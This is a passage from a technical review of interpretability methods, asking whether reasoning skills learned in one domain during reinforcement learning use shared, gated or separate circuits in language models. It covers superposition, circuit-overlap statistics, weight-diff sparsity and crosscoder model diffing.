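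Pass@k can also mislead. The base Qwen model answered every GPQA question correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts, but so would a model guessing among four options. On small tests, a few rarely solved problems can change the score at large k. After mathematics training, the number of AIME 2024 problems Qwen solved fell from 27 to 25 out of 30, but the base model had solved one of those two problems only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once.

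### Asymmetry under each hypothesis

If the matrix still shows almost no transfer between two domains after the controls, the cause could be a closed gate or a separate circuit, since the toy model showed that both produce this result. Each hypothesis can also accommodate asymmetric transfer, such as logic training adding 24 points to mathematics while mathematics training added only 9 to logic.

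If the circuit is shared, both kinds of training strengthen it, and something else limits the logic score. For example, a knights-and-knaves puzzle might require the model to turn each statement into a condition on who is lying, a step that mathematics problems rarely exercise. If the circuit is gated by domain, pretraining has left the mathematics gate easy to open, so any training opens it, while the logic gate needs logic data. If the circuits are parallel, pretraining has already built a good mathematics circuit, and any training that gets the model to write out its work increases the use of that circuit. Logic has no comparable circuit until logic training builds one. Yang and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data are the cause, and the GURU paper suggests the same, but this is compatible with all three accounts.

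Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation that does not refer to circuits. In their mathematical model, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and training mainly changes the picking. For a single training problem A and a test problem B, the rule is

new chance of a strategy on B ∝ old chance on B × (new chance on A / old chance on A)ᶜ

where c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose the model picks algebra 30% of the time and trial of every case 70% of the time, and training on A raises algebra to 90%. With c = 0.5, algebra on B rises to about 66%. If B needs algebra, this is positive transfer. If B needs trial of every case, the chance of picking the right strategy drops from 70% to 34%, although the similarity between A and B is the same. Some evidence for such a shift comes from 240 questions on which the researchers sorted Qwen's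 solutions by method. Mathematics training reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Their model simply assumes a common library of strategies, however, so it can't be used to argue that one exists.

The order of training creates another asymmetry. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a science specialist scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4%, whereas training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8%. Training on mathematics, science and logic together gave 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic, both higher than the specialist's score in that domain, so the domains can coexist in the same weights. The later mathematics training could have lowered the science score by retuning a shared circuit, shifting a gate, or overwriting a separate circuit that used some of the same weights. But 25.4% is also about the score for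 guessing, so someone should rescore the answers before trying to explain the loss.

Test scores would be more useful for measuring learning speed. An experimenter could give small, equal amounts of logic data to a mathematics specialist and to a model that had received only format training on the same mathematics problems. The specialist should learn logic faster if mathematics training strengthened circuits that logic also uses, and at about the same rate as the other model if the circuits are separate. Yang and colleagues come close to this test. Their model scored 87.8% when trained on logic after mathematics and 88.1% when trained on logic alone, but these scores are from the end of training, when a model that started more slowly has had time to catch up. Even if the specialist did learn faster, the cause could be either a shared circuit or a gate that a little logic data opens. Telling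 these apart requires changing the signal inside the model.

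## Deciding what counts as the same circuit

Before changing a signal inside the model, an experimenter has to decide what counts as a part of a circuit, such as a block or a neuron. Two domains can share most of the blocks they use but almost none of the neurons, so this choice can determine whether the experiment finds a shared circuit.

### Sharing a neuron without sharing a computation

The main reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds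 to several unrelated features.

An even smaller case shows why this matters for counting. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) fits three colours into two neurons by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. With invented labels in place of the colours, the code looks like this:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong product in a calculation | 1 | 0 |
| Unclosed bracket in a program | −0.5 | 0.87 |
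| French text | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later part of the model reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the feature's entry for that neuron in the table and adding the results. If a program has an unclosed bracket, the bracket reading is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The wrong-product reading is −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. If both faults occurred at once, each reading would drop to 0.5, but this interference is tolerable as long as the two rarely coincide.

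Suppose an experimenter now ablates neuron 1. The wrong-product signal disappears and the bracket reading falls from 1 to 0.75. The ablation therefore seems to confirm that neuron 1 belongs on the parts lists for both mathematics and code, even though checking products has nothing to do with finding brackets.

Networks can also compute in superposition. Calculating an absolute value normally takes two neurons per feature, but Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to do it approximately for 100 features. When each feature was very rarely active, every neuron helped with the calculation for many features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows how one layer can compute more logical ANDs than it has neurons.

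*Circuits in Superposition 2* extends the idea to whole circuits that run through several layers. The number of circuits that fit grows roughly as D²/(z²d²), where D is the number of neurons per layer in the large network, d is the number per layer in each small circuit, and z is the maximum number of circuits active at once. With D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 3, about 100,000 circuits fit, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If each circuit had its own neurons, only 1,000 would fit. These results come from toy networks and mathematical constructions, so they don't show how much of this happens in a large language model.

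Unrelated circuits can share weights too, which *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) calls circuit superposition. Training on mathematics and training on code could therefore change the same weight for unrelated reasons.

### Blocks look shared, neurons look separate

Li and Subramani measured how much the unit matters in five language models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3-4B. Three of their six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, and finishing a sentence with the right one of two names. The other three used multiple-choice questions, one about the colours of objects and two about school science (an easy and a hard set from the ARC benchmark).

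For each task, they took 1,000 prompts and paired each with an altered version that had a different answer. They then used an attribution method, either EAP-IG or RelP, which estimates how much each component contributes to the difference without a separate run for every component. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a component's activity by how steeply the log-probability of the correct answer changes with that activity. RelP uses the same kind of product but traces the response back through the layers by different rules. The highest-scoring 10% of components formed each prompt's circuit, and the task's circuit contained the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

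The researchers asked whether a task's circuit is consistent, so that most of the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, and whether it is specific to the task. They measured specificity by ablation:

specificity gap for task A = (points lost on A when A's circuit is removed) − (average points lost on A when another task's circuit is removed)

They ran the whole procedure on heads and MLP blocks, then again on single MLP neurons.

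| Measure | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than a random control did, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. But removing another task's circuit did about as much harm. The RelP gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

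Neuron circuits were specific to each task but inconsistent across prompts. Removing a task's own neurons usually harmed performance on it far more than removing another task's, yet those neurons made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical prompt. The overall pattern held when the researchers set neuron activity to its average instead of zero.

Ablation can therefore seem to support either hypothesis in the same model. Li and Subramani's tasks all end in a short answer, so nobody knows whether long written solutions would show the same split between blocks and neurons.

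Addition was the one clear exception at the coarse level. The researchers also compared pairs of tasks and removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not the other's. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task itself, but removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the rest. Some specialised machinery is evidently large enough to detect at the level of whole heads and blocks.

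The choice of attribution method also matters. When Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP to the same task, the two circuits of heads and blocks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 when they applied EAP-IG to two different tasks. EAP-IG selects more MLP blocks and more early layers than RelP does, so some of the similarity between tasks probably comes from the method. Comparing a mathematics circuit from one paper with a code circuit from another could therefore mostly measure the difference between the papers' methods. Circuits of neurons gave a more sensible result, with a higher overlap for one task under two methods (0.16) than for different tasks under one method (an average of at most 0.12).

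### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap means little without the figure that random selection would produce. Suppose two random sets each contain a fraction q of all the parts. They share q² of the parts, and together they cover 2q − q², so the expected Jaccard overlap is approximately

q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

The Jaccard overlap expected by chance is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, for two 10% sets and about 0.18 for two 30% sets. Ding and colleagues found overlaps below 0.19 between their specialists' most changed neurons. An overlap of 0.19 would be more than three times the chance level for 10% sets, even though it sounds low.

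The formula assumes that every part is equally likely to be selected, which is far from true for heads and blocks. The instruction-tuned Gemma model has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, but its EAP-IG circuits contain about 23 components, nearly all of them blocks. Two random choices of 23 blocks out of 26 would share about 20, for an expected overlap of 0.79. The measured overlaps in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, so the high proportion of blocks could explain most of them. Only about three blocks lie outside the circuit, so a random control drawn from the remaining parts cannot match its mix of heads and blocks.

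The Llama models give better evidence of sharing. Each has 672 heads and 28 blocks, and a typical circuit has about 38 heads and 20 blocks. Random sets with the same numbers of heads and blocks would overlap by roughly 0.16, while the measured overlap for the Llama and Qwen models averaged between 0.45 and 0.49.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, correct for chance with the formula

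normalised overlap = (J − J_random) / (1 − J_random)

where J is the measured overlap and J_random comes from random sets of the same sizes. They calculate J separately for heads and neurons and then average the two, so a method's preference for one type can't inflate the result. With J = 0.47 and J_random = 0.16, the normalised overlap is 0.37.

Jaccard overlap also penalises differences in size. A circuit of 10 parts that lies entirely inside a circuit of 100 scores 0.10. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) therefore also divides the number of shared parts by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 1 here. This measure would suit a comparison of a short arithmetic check with a long proof, where one circuit may contain the other.

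A comparison also needs an estimate of the highest overlap the method can produce. To get one, the experimenter can split the mathematics problems in half and find a circuit from each half with the same method. If those two circuits overlap by only 0.60, an overlap of 0.55 between mathematics and code is close to that maximum.

### What feature dictionaries fix and what they add

A good dictionary would remove the false sharing in the example by giving wrong products and unclosed brackets separate entries, even though they use the same neuron. On Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani tried published dictionaries with about 16,000 entries per layer. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. They were about as specific, with a gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy against 29.7% for neurons. But they were only slightly more consistent,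 with an average of 17.3% of a prompt's circuit appearing in the task's circuit, against 9.4% for neurons.

In the task of choosing a name, at least half of the prompts had 256 features in common, but removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A search for features common to mathematics solutions could likewise find those that encode the layout of a worked answer rather than the reasoning.

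Dictionary size can also affect the result, because a larger dictionary tends to split a feature into several narrower ones. A small dictionary might have a single entry for "error in an intermediate result" that is active in both mathematics and code, while a larger one might have separate entries for "wrong product" and "wrong variable value". The small dictionary would then favour the shared-circuit hypothesis and the large one the parallel-circuits hypothesis, even though the model is the same. Li and Subramani checked three tasks with dictionaries four times as large and found consistency almost unchanged, so splitting probably doesn't explain their result. They did not test whether splitting changes the overlap between tasks.

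Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. When the dictionaries had 131,000 entries and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, a small older model, and got more reassuring results. On average, a feature from one run had about a 75% chance of having a close match in another. Masking the features that almost never reappeared did much less damage to the model's predictions than masking stable ones, even when four times as many were masked. As a group, these unstable features also covered much the same region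 of activity in every run, which suggests that the dictionaries were dividing up the same space in different ways.

If an experimenter trained one dictionary on the mathematics specialist and another on the code specialist, many of the mismatched features could be due to the dictionaries' random starting weights. A safer design uses one dictionary for both models, repeats the comparison with several seeds, and relies on the features that recur.

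Finally, a dictionary leaves out part of the activity. Li and Subramani used dictionaries that missed between 6% and 53% of the variance, depending on the layer. They held this remainder fixed during their ablations, so their feature circuits couldn't include any of it.

### Five standards of sameness

Whether two domains use the same circuit depends on the unit, the method and the dictionary, so anyone who claims that they do should say by what standard. The table lists five standards and what each hypothesis requires under them for one named skill, such as checking an intermediate result.

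| Standard | Shared circuit | Domain-gated | Parallel circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same parts | Required | Required, except for the gate | Must differ |
| Same features | Required | Required, except for the gate's signal | May match |
| Same connections | Required | Required inside the shared machinery | Must differ |
| Same input-output function | Required | May differ until the gates match | May match |
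| Interchangeable under intervention | Required | Required once the gates match | Should usually fail |

Because of superposition, two circuits that share components count as the same only if those components also do the same job in both. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found a case that meets both conditions when GPT-2 Small continued sequences of numerals, number words and months. In all three tasks, one attention head detects neighbouring members of the sequence, a later head carries this information to the end of the text, and a third attends to the most recent member. Removing the third head reduced performance by between 28% and 43%, depending on the task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports similar reuse between two less closely related tasks.

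Connections matter to a task in varying degrees, so whether two tasks share a circuit depends on the cutoff. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored about 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B by how much removing each one affected addition. Sun repeated this for 64 kinds of problem, from one digit plus one digit up to eight plus eight, and correlated the connection rankings between kinds. If a correlation of 0.4 counts as the same circuit, all 64 kinds belong to one family. At 0.6 there are roughly five families, and close to 1 each kind is its own family. A cutoff that separates mathematics from code is informative only if it doesn't also split mathematics into dozens of circuits.

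Different parts can also do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues gave three vision-language models five tasks in both text and image form, such as counting the bananas in a list or in a picture. After correction for chance, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. When the researchers swapped components between the two circuits, performance hardly changed if the components were those that process the question or those that produce the answer, but it fell sharply if they were those that process the list or picture.

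An equal function isn't enough to make a shared circuit, however, because training one of two separate copies would do nothing for the other.

Low overlap doesn't establish parallel circuits either, because one task can have several circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that if two largely different sets of connections contribute nearly the same thing to the output, either set alone can preserve the model's accuracy. A search that keeps only enough connections to preserve accuracy might return one set for mathematics and the other for code, even if the model uses both sets in both domains.

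Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, seem to have found sharing of this hidden kind. They studied questions about cycles, such as which day comes two days after Wednesday, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For seven kinds of cycle, including weekdays, months and musical notes, they found the neurons in one layer that sufficed for the task. The lists had a median Jaccard overlap of only 0.122. They then set the neurons on one task's list to zero while the model worked on another task, and filled them with activity recorded during the first task. The score was

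restoration = (lead after filling − lead after zeroing) / (original lead − lead after zeroing)

where the lead is how far the correct answer's score exceeds that of the best wrong one. Activity from a question with the same shift, such as two steps forward, restored 0.651 more than activity from a question with a different shift. The second task thus depended on neurons that were mostly missing from its own list, and those neurons seem to have carried the same operation in both tasks. The result comes from one layer, and the researchers excluded prompts on which zeroing had little effect, so it doesn't show how often such sharing occurs.

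A successful exchange doesn't prove that the two domains share a circuit, because two separate circuits could write their results to the residual stream in the same form, and later parts of the model could then use either one. If the circuits are parallel, ablating the mathematics circuit should barely reduce performance on code. A failed exchange is also ambiguous, because a closed gate can block activity that a shared circuit would otherwise use. To test for that, the experimenter has to repeat the exchange with the gate set to the same value in both domains.

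## Comparing which weights each domain's training changed

An experimenter can compare specialist models without running them by subtracting the base model's weights from each specialist's. This takes less compute than any other form of diffing, but it doesn't show which parts the model uses in each domain, only which ones training changed.

### Subtracting, thresholding and comparing

The experimenter trains a mathematics specialist and a code specialist from one base model, with the same algorithm, learning rate and number of updates, then trains each again with a different random seed. After subtracting the base weights, they mark every weight whose difference exceeds a threshold. They then calculate the Jaccard overlap of the marked sets and compare it with the chance level and with the overlap between two seeds:

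domain effect = (overlap of two seeds of one domain) − (overlap of two domains)

Suppose the sets of weights changed by training on mathematics and by training on code overlap by 0.48. If the sets from two mathematics runs overlap by 0.50, the domain barely affects which weights change. If they overlap by 0.80, the domain has a large effect.

The threshold for counting a weight as changed matters because most released models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values is about 0.0001 for a weight of 0.02, but about 0.0000005 for a weight of 0.0001. A fixed threshold of 0.00001 therefore detects every stored change to the larger weight but misses changes of up to 10% in the smaller one. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative threshold of 0.1%, which detects any change in a stored value,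 and reports that 53.8% of the weights in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics specialist, did not change. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the fixed threshold to the same model and reports 77.4% unchanged.

### Why so few weights seem to change

The finding that reinforcement learning changes few weights comes from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared public checkpoints from before and after training, using the fixed threshold, and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread across nearly every matrix of the model. In two experiments, the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning but trained only these weights, and the resulting models scored at least as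 well overall as the originals.

Later work traces much of the sparsity to number precision and small learning rates, so such a subnetwork may not be a reasoning circuit. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit values stay the same. The trainer keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight, but the model computes with a 16-bit version, which changes only after the 32-bit copy has moved by roughly 1/256 of its value. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, each step moves a weight by about that amount, so a weight of 0.02 needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changes.

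*AuroraRL* (2026) reports similar sparsity at an even lower learning rate. Under 1% of the 16-bit values changed per step for most of an 800-step run. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite an earlier finding that training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminates the sparsity.

An "unchanged" weight may thus have changed by less than 16-bit storage can record, and many such small changes can together alter the model's behaviour. Experimenters who train their own specialists should save and compare the 32-bit copies. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that 16-bit storage can also distort the result of combining several specialists' weight changes.

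Where the visible changes fall depends on how the base model happens to store its computations, as well as on precision and what the model has to learn. Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights in selected layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes, then trained it. The overlap with the weights changed in an ordinary run fell to the chance level in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others.

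### Overlap between seeds, datasets and domains

Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model twice on the same data with different seeds. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. They also trained the model on answers to mathematics problems and compared the result with training on general preference data. Of the weights that the mathematics data changed, 67.1% also changed with the preference data, with the same 36.7% expected by chance. By this measure, the overlap was at least as high with different data as with a different seed. The comparison isn't quite even, because the mathematics run changed fewer weights, and these may be the ones that change most easily. The runs also used DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, so the result may not hold for RLVR.

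*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares RLVR specialists in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use, all trained from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B-Base. In the layer examined most closely, the overlap between changed weights was 0.45 to 0.48 for every pair of domains, and mathematics overlapped with tool use as much as with code. The directions of change varied more between pairs. Among weights that two specialists had both changed, the changes for mathematics, code and science were more similar to one another than to those for the other two domains.

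The table shows these results on the Jaccard scale, with the first two rows converted from the percentages above. It also includes five specialist and mixed-domain models that Zhu and colleagues compared, all trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model using various datasets and algorithms.

| Runs compared | Overlap of changed weights | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference data, two seeds | 0.43 | 0.22 |
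| Preference data and mathematics data | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Five runs with different data and algorithms | 0.55–0.60 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Any two of five RLVR domains | 0.45–0.48 | 0.18 |

The overlap is about twice the chance level between two seeds and 2.6 times the chance level between two RLVR domains. These comparisons use different base models and thresholds, so they don't show that domains overlap more than seeds do. The table gives no evidence that each domain changes its own set of weights, but the overlap isn't good evidence for a shared circuit either. The chance level assumes that every weight is equally likely to change, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that visible changes are more common in small weights, which need less movement to reach the next stored value. Any two runs should therefore overlap by more than chance, regardless of the training domain. A better control would use random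 sets of weights with the same mix of sizes as the changed weights.

Two models' weight changes can be nearly orthogonal even when both were trained on the same domain. *Sparsity Curse* found this in almost every layer for two mathematics specialists with a common base, and again for a pair of larger models. The training recipes also differed within each pair, so this is not a clean test of two seeds. The paper concludes that separate runs reinforce different circuits for the same task, but weight directions can't establish that, since different changes can strengthen the same circuit. Low cosines between domains, such as the 0.05 or less that Wu and colleagues measured in one layer, therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence of parallel circuits.

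### Changed neurons and active neurons

The hypotheses make more distinct predictions when researchers measure which parts of the model each domain uses as well as which parts its training changes. In the simplest version of the shared-circuit hypothesis, training in every domain strengthens the same parts, and every domain uses them. In the simplest version of the parallel hypothesis, each domain uses its own parts, and its training changes only those.

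| Hypothesis | Overlap of changed neurons | Overlap of active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared circuit, simplest version | High, close to that of two seeds | High |
| Domain-gated | Low if training moves the gates, high if it strengthens the common machinery | High, except for the gates |
| Parallel circuits, simplest version | Low | Low, except for neurons that handle text in general |

Ding and colleagues made both measurements on the four specialists described earlier. They trained each specialist from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which was already a reasoning model, on 5,120 examples from its domain with a learning rate of 0.000001. In each specialist, 77% to 89% of the weights changed by less than 0.0000001 and by less than 0.1% of their original value.

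To rank the neurons by change, they summed the squared changes in each neuron's input and output weights. To rank them by activity, they averaged the size of each neuron's output over a domain's text. The overlap between the most changed neurons was below 0.19 for every pair of domains, while the overlap between the most active neurons was 0.515 for mathematics and question answering.

If these figures reflect the circuits, neither simple account fits. If every domain strengthened the same parts of a single circuit, the changed neurons should overlap heavily, and if the circuits were fully separate, the active neurons should overlap little. The evidence against the simple shared account is weaker, because Ding and colleagues trained each specialist only once. If two mathematics runs also overlapped by only 0.19, the low figure would reflect chance differences between runs.

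We would expect this pattern if training changed separate gates on a shared circuit, but it doesn't prove that gates exist. Training in each domain could strengthen the same circuit through different inputs, as in the earlier example of two heads that feed one checking block. Separate circuits could also use the same neurons in superposition. To establish that a gate exists, an experimenter has to change a signal and observe the shared circuit respond, and measuring either overlap doesn't include this test.

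Active overlap can also be high because of something unrelated to reasoning. Some neurons are active on almost any text, perhaps because they process grammar or punctuation, so they appear on every domain's list. If they fill half of each list and the other halves match only by chance, the overlap is about 0.36.

Creative writing gives a rough estimate of this effect. Its active neurons overlap with those of the other three domains by 0.263 to 0.296, so even writing and reasoning share about 44% of each list. If the same neurons account for 44% of the mathematics and question-answering lists, the overlap of the remaining neurons is about 0.27. That is still far above the chance level of 0.03, but well below the 0.515 for the full lists. Some of the remaining overlap may come from shared subject matter, since the questions cover technical fields. A useful control would measure activity while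 the model copies a finished mathematics solution. Neurons that are just as active then are probably responding to the text and not solving the problem.

Another of the study's results is ambiguous in the same way. Averaged over all pairs of domains, 97% of the neurons that changed heavily in both specialists were also among the most active in both domains. Those neurons could be part of shared reasoning circuits, or they could be always-active neurons that any training changes.

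### Update directions and gradients

Ding and colleagues measured whether two specialists changed the same neuron in compatible or opposing directions. They used the cosine between the two changes, which is positive for compatible changes and negative for opposing ones. The average cosine was clearly positive at every depth for code and mathematics, but its sign depended on the layer for mathematics and question answering.

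These directions fit some of the test scores. Training on code alone raised the mathematics score from 43.2% to 59.6%. But training on question answering alone also raised it, to 55.3%, while question-answering training after a mathematics stage lowered it from 66.5% to 59.9%. So whether two domains help or harm each other depends partly on what the model has already learned. The training runs limited responses to 16,384 tokens, so some of the gains over the base model may come from learning to finish sooner.

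The conflict is even less visible in the gradients. When Ding and colleagues trained on all four domains together, the cosine between the whole-model gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed near zero. They found consistent conflict in some individual attention and MLP modules and agreement in others, but these cosines were small too.

A near-zero cosine is compatible with serious damage. If later training moves the weights by δ, the mathematics loss changes by

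change in loss = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the mathematics gradient at the starting point and H describes how sharply the loss curves along the path. Once mathematics training has converged, g is small and the second term can dominate. Suppose the loss rises by 50x² + 0.1y² when two groups of weights move by x and y. If question-answering training moves them by 0.1 and 1, the loss rises by 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Undoing only the first movement removes five-sixths of the damage, even though it makes up just 1% of the squared length of the change.

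In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient cosine predicts damage. The two domains' gradients pointed in broadly the same direction in nine of 16 trials, but some of these trials showed substantial damage. The correlation between gradient cosine and later damage was only −0.19 for the whole model and −0.22 for individual modules. Damage correlated more strongly with how far one update raised the probabilities of tokens that the previous update had lowered (0.40, with a wide 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.69).

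### Undoing the damage

Ding and colleagues then tested whether a small part of the question-answering update had caused the loss in mathematics. They trained the model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. For each MLP neuron, they multiplied three scores: how active it was in both mathematics and question answering, how much the question-answering stage had changed it, and how strongly that change opposed the one from mathematics training. They reset the highest-scoring neurons to their values from before the question-answering stage, without further training.

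Restoring 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20.4% of the 6.6 points lost in mathematics, while restoring a random 1.3% slightly lowered the score. Restoring 9.8% of a larger set that included parts of attention heads recovered 57.4% of the loss, raising the mathematics score from 59.9% to 63.7%. The question-answering score fell by 0.13 points, about 7% of what it had gained in its own training stage.

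The harmful part of the update is therefore largely separable from the part that improved question answering. This counts against a shared circuit in which every gain in one domain harms the other. However, a misplaced gate could also be separable, and so could changes to a separate mathematics circuit that uses some of the same weights. The experiment also does not show that shared activity locates the damage. Without the activity score, recovery at the 1.3% budget fell only from 20.4% to 18.3%, a difference of 0.14 points on the mathematics tests. The researchers report no random control for accuracy at the 9.8% budget.

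Retraining on mathematics worked better. After all four stages, the mathematics score was 57.7%, and a 135-step refresh on mathematics alone raised it to 66.0%. Each of the other scores changed by less than 0.6 points. On a second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a 45-step refresh also restored the mathematics score, but question-answering training had lowered it by only 0.6 points, which could be noise in a single run.

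The first model regained 8.4 points in the 135-step refresh, compared with the 6.9 points it gained in the 180 steps of its original mathematics stage. Relearning was somewhat faster than learning, which suggests that much of the mathematics circuitry survived the later stages. This is compatible with all three hypotheses.

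## Comparing internal features before and after training

Researchers also compare the features active in a model before and after training, because a list of changed weights doesn't show what the model computes differently.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder avoids the mismatch between separately trained dictionaries by describing both models with one. The experimenter runs the same text through both models and records the residual stream at one layer, usually near the middle. For each token, an encoder turns the two recorded vectors into one list of feature activities f₁, f₂, f₃, …, most of them zero. Two decoders then rebuild the vectors from that list:

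base model: **x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

specialist: **x**′ ≈ **b**′ + f₁**d**₁′ + f₂**d**₂′ + …

The activities are the same in both lines, so any difference between the models has to appear in the constants and directions. A feature that matters more in the specialist gets a longer direction there. The usual measure of which model a feature belongs to is

ownership = length of **d**′ / (length of **d** + length of **d**′)

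A feature with lengths 1 and 1 scores 0.5, meaning both models have it equally. One with lengths 1 and 3 scores 0.75, and one that exists only in the specialist scores 1.

### Features that only seem new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that this measure can be badly wrong. The original crosscoder keeps its dictionary sparse by penalizing each feature in proportion to its activity times the sum of its two lengths. This penalty causes two errors.

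In complete shrinkage, the penalty sets a weak feature's length to zero for one model. Suppose a feature has activity 1 and contributes 0.15 to the base model and 1 to the specialist. The penalty is 0.4 per unit of length. The best length d for a contribution c minimises (c − d)² + 0.4d, which gives d = c − 0.2, or zero if c is below 0.2. The specialist's length is 0.8 and the base model's is zero. The ownership score is then 1, so the feature looks new even though training only strengthened it.

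In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a feature that both models share into two entries, one for each model. A single entry with length 1 in both models has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two entries, each with length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared entry.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature's direction in the trained model and find the multiple of it, β, that best fits each model's activity. A ratio β_base/β_trained near 0 means the feature is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. The original crosscoder assigned 3,176 features to the chat model alone, and most of them failed checks of this kind. They recommend a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and drops the rest. Under this rule, a split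 feature counts as two toward that number while a shared feature counts as one, and the rule does not push short directions to zero.

Crosscoders can also miss features that belong to only one model. They have to reconstruct both models' activations, so they learn common features first and may never learn rare, exclusive ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes those features' directions in the other model at zero. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

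*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. Narrow training changes a model's activity only slightly, so the dictionary's limited space goes to features that both models share. The method adds a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models' activity, and lets only the non-shared features contribute to that prediction. The paper tests it on models with implanted behaviours, such as false beliefs, but not on models specialised for reasoning.

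Both kinds of error could favour the wrong hypothesis. If mathematics training strengthened a feature a lot and code training a little, shrinkage could make the feature look exclusive to mathematics, which would favour parallel circuits. A bias towards common features would favour a shared circuit.

### One feature for tool calls

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used dedicated-feature crosscoders to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. When they amplified one feature from the part of the dictionary reserved for the trained model, its rate of choosing a correct tool rose by 65 points. With a standard crosscoder, a similar gain of 70 points required 33 features.

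A single feature that controls whether the model calls a tool looks like a gate, but it may control the format of the call, since it is most active on the markers that surround one. The researchers also tested each setting on only 40 prompts, picked the best setting, and didn't retest it on new prompts. Just replacing the trained model's activity with the crosscoder's approximation raised the model's score from 19% to 50% on average, so the score responds strongly to changes that have little to do with this feature.

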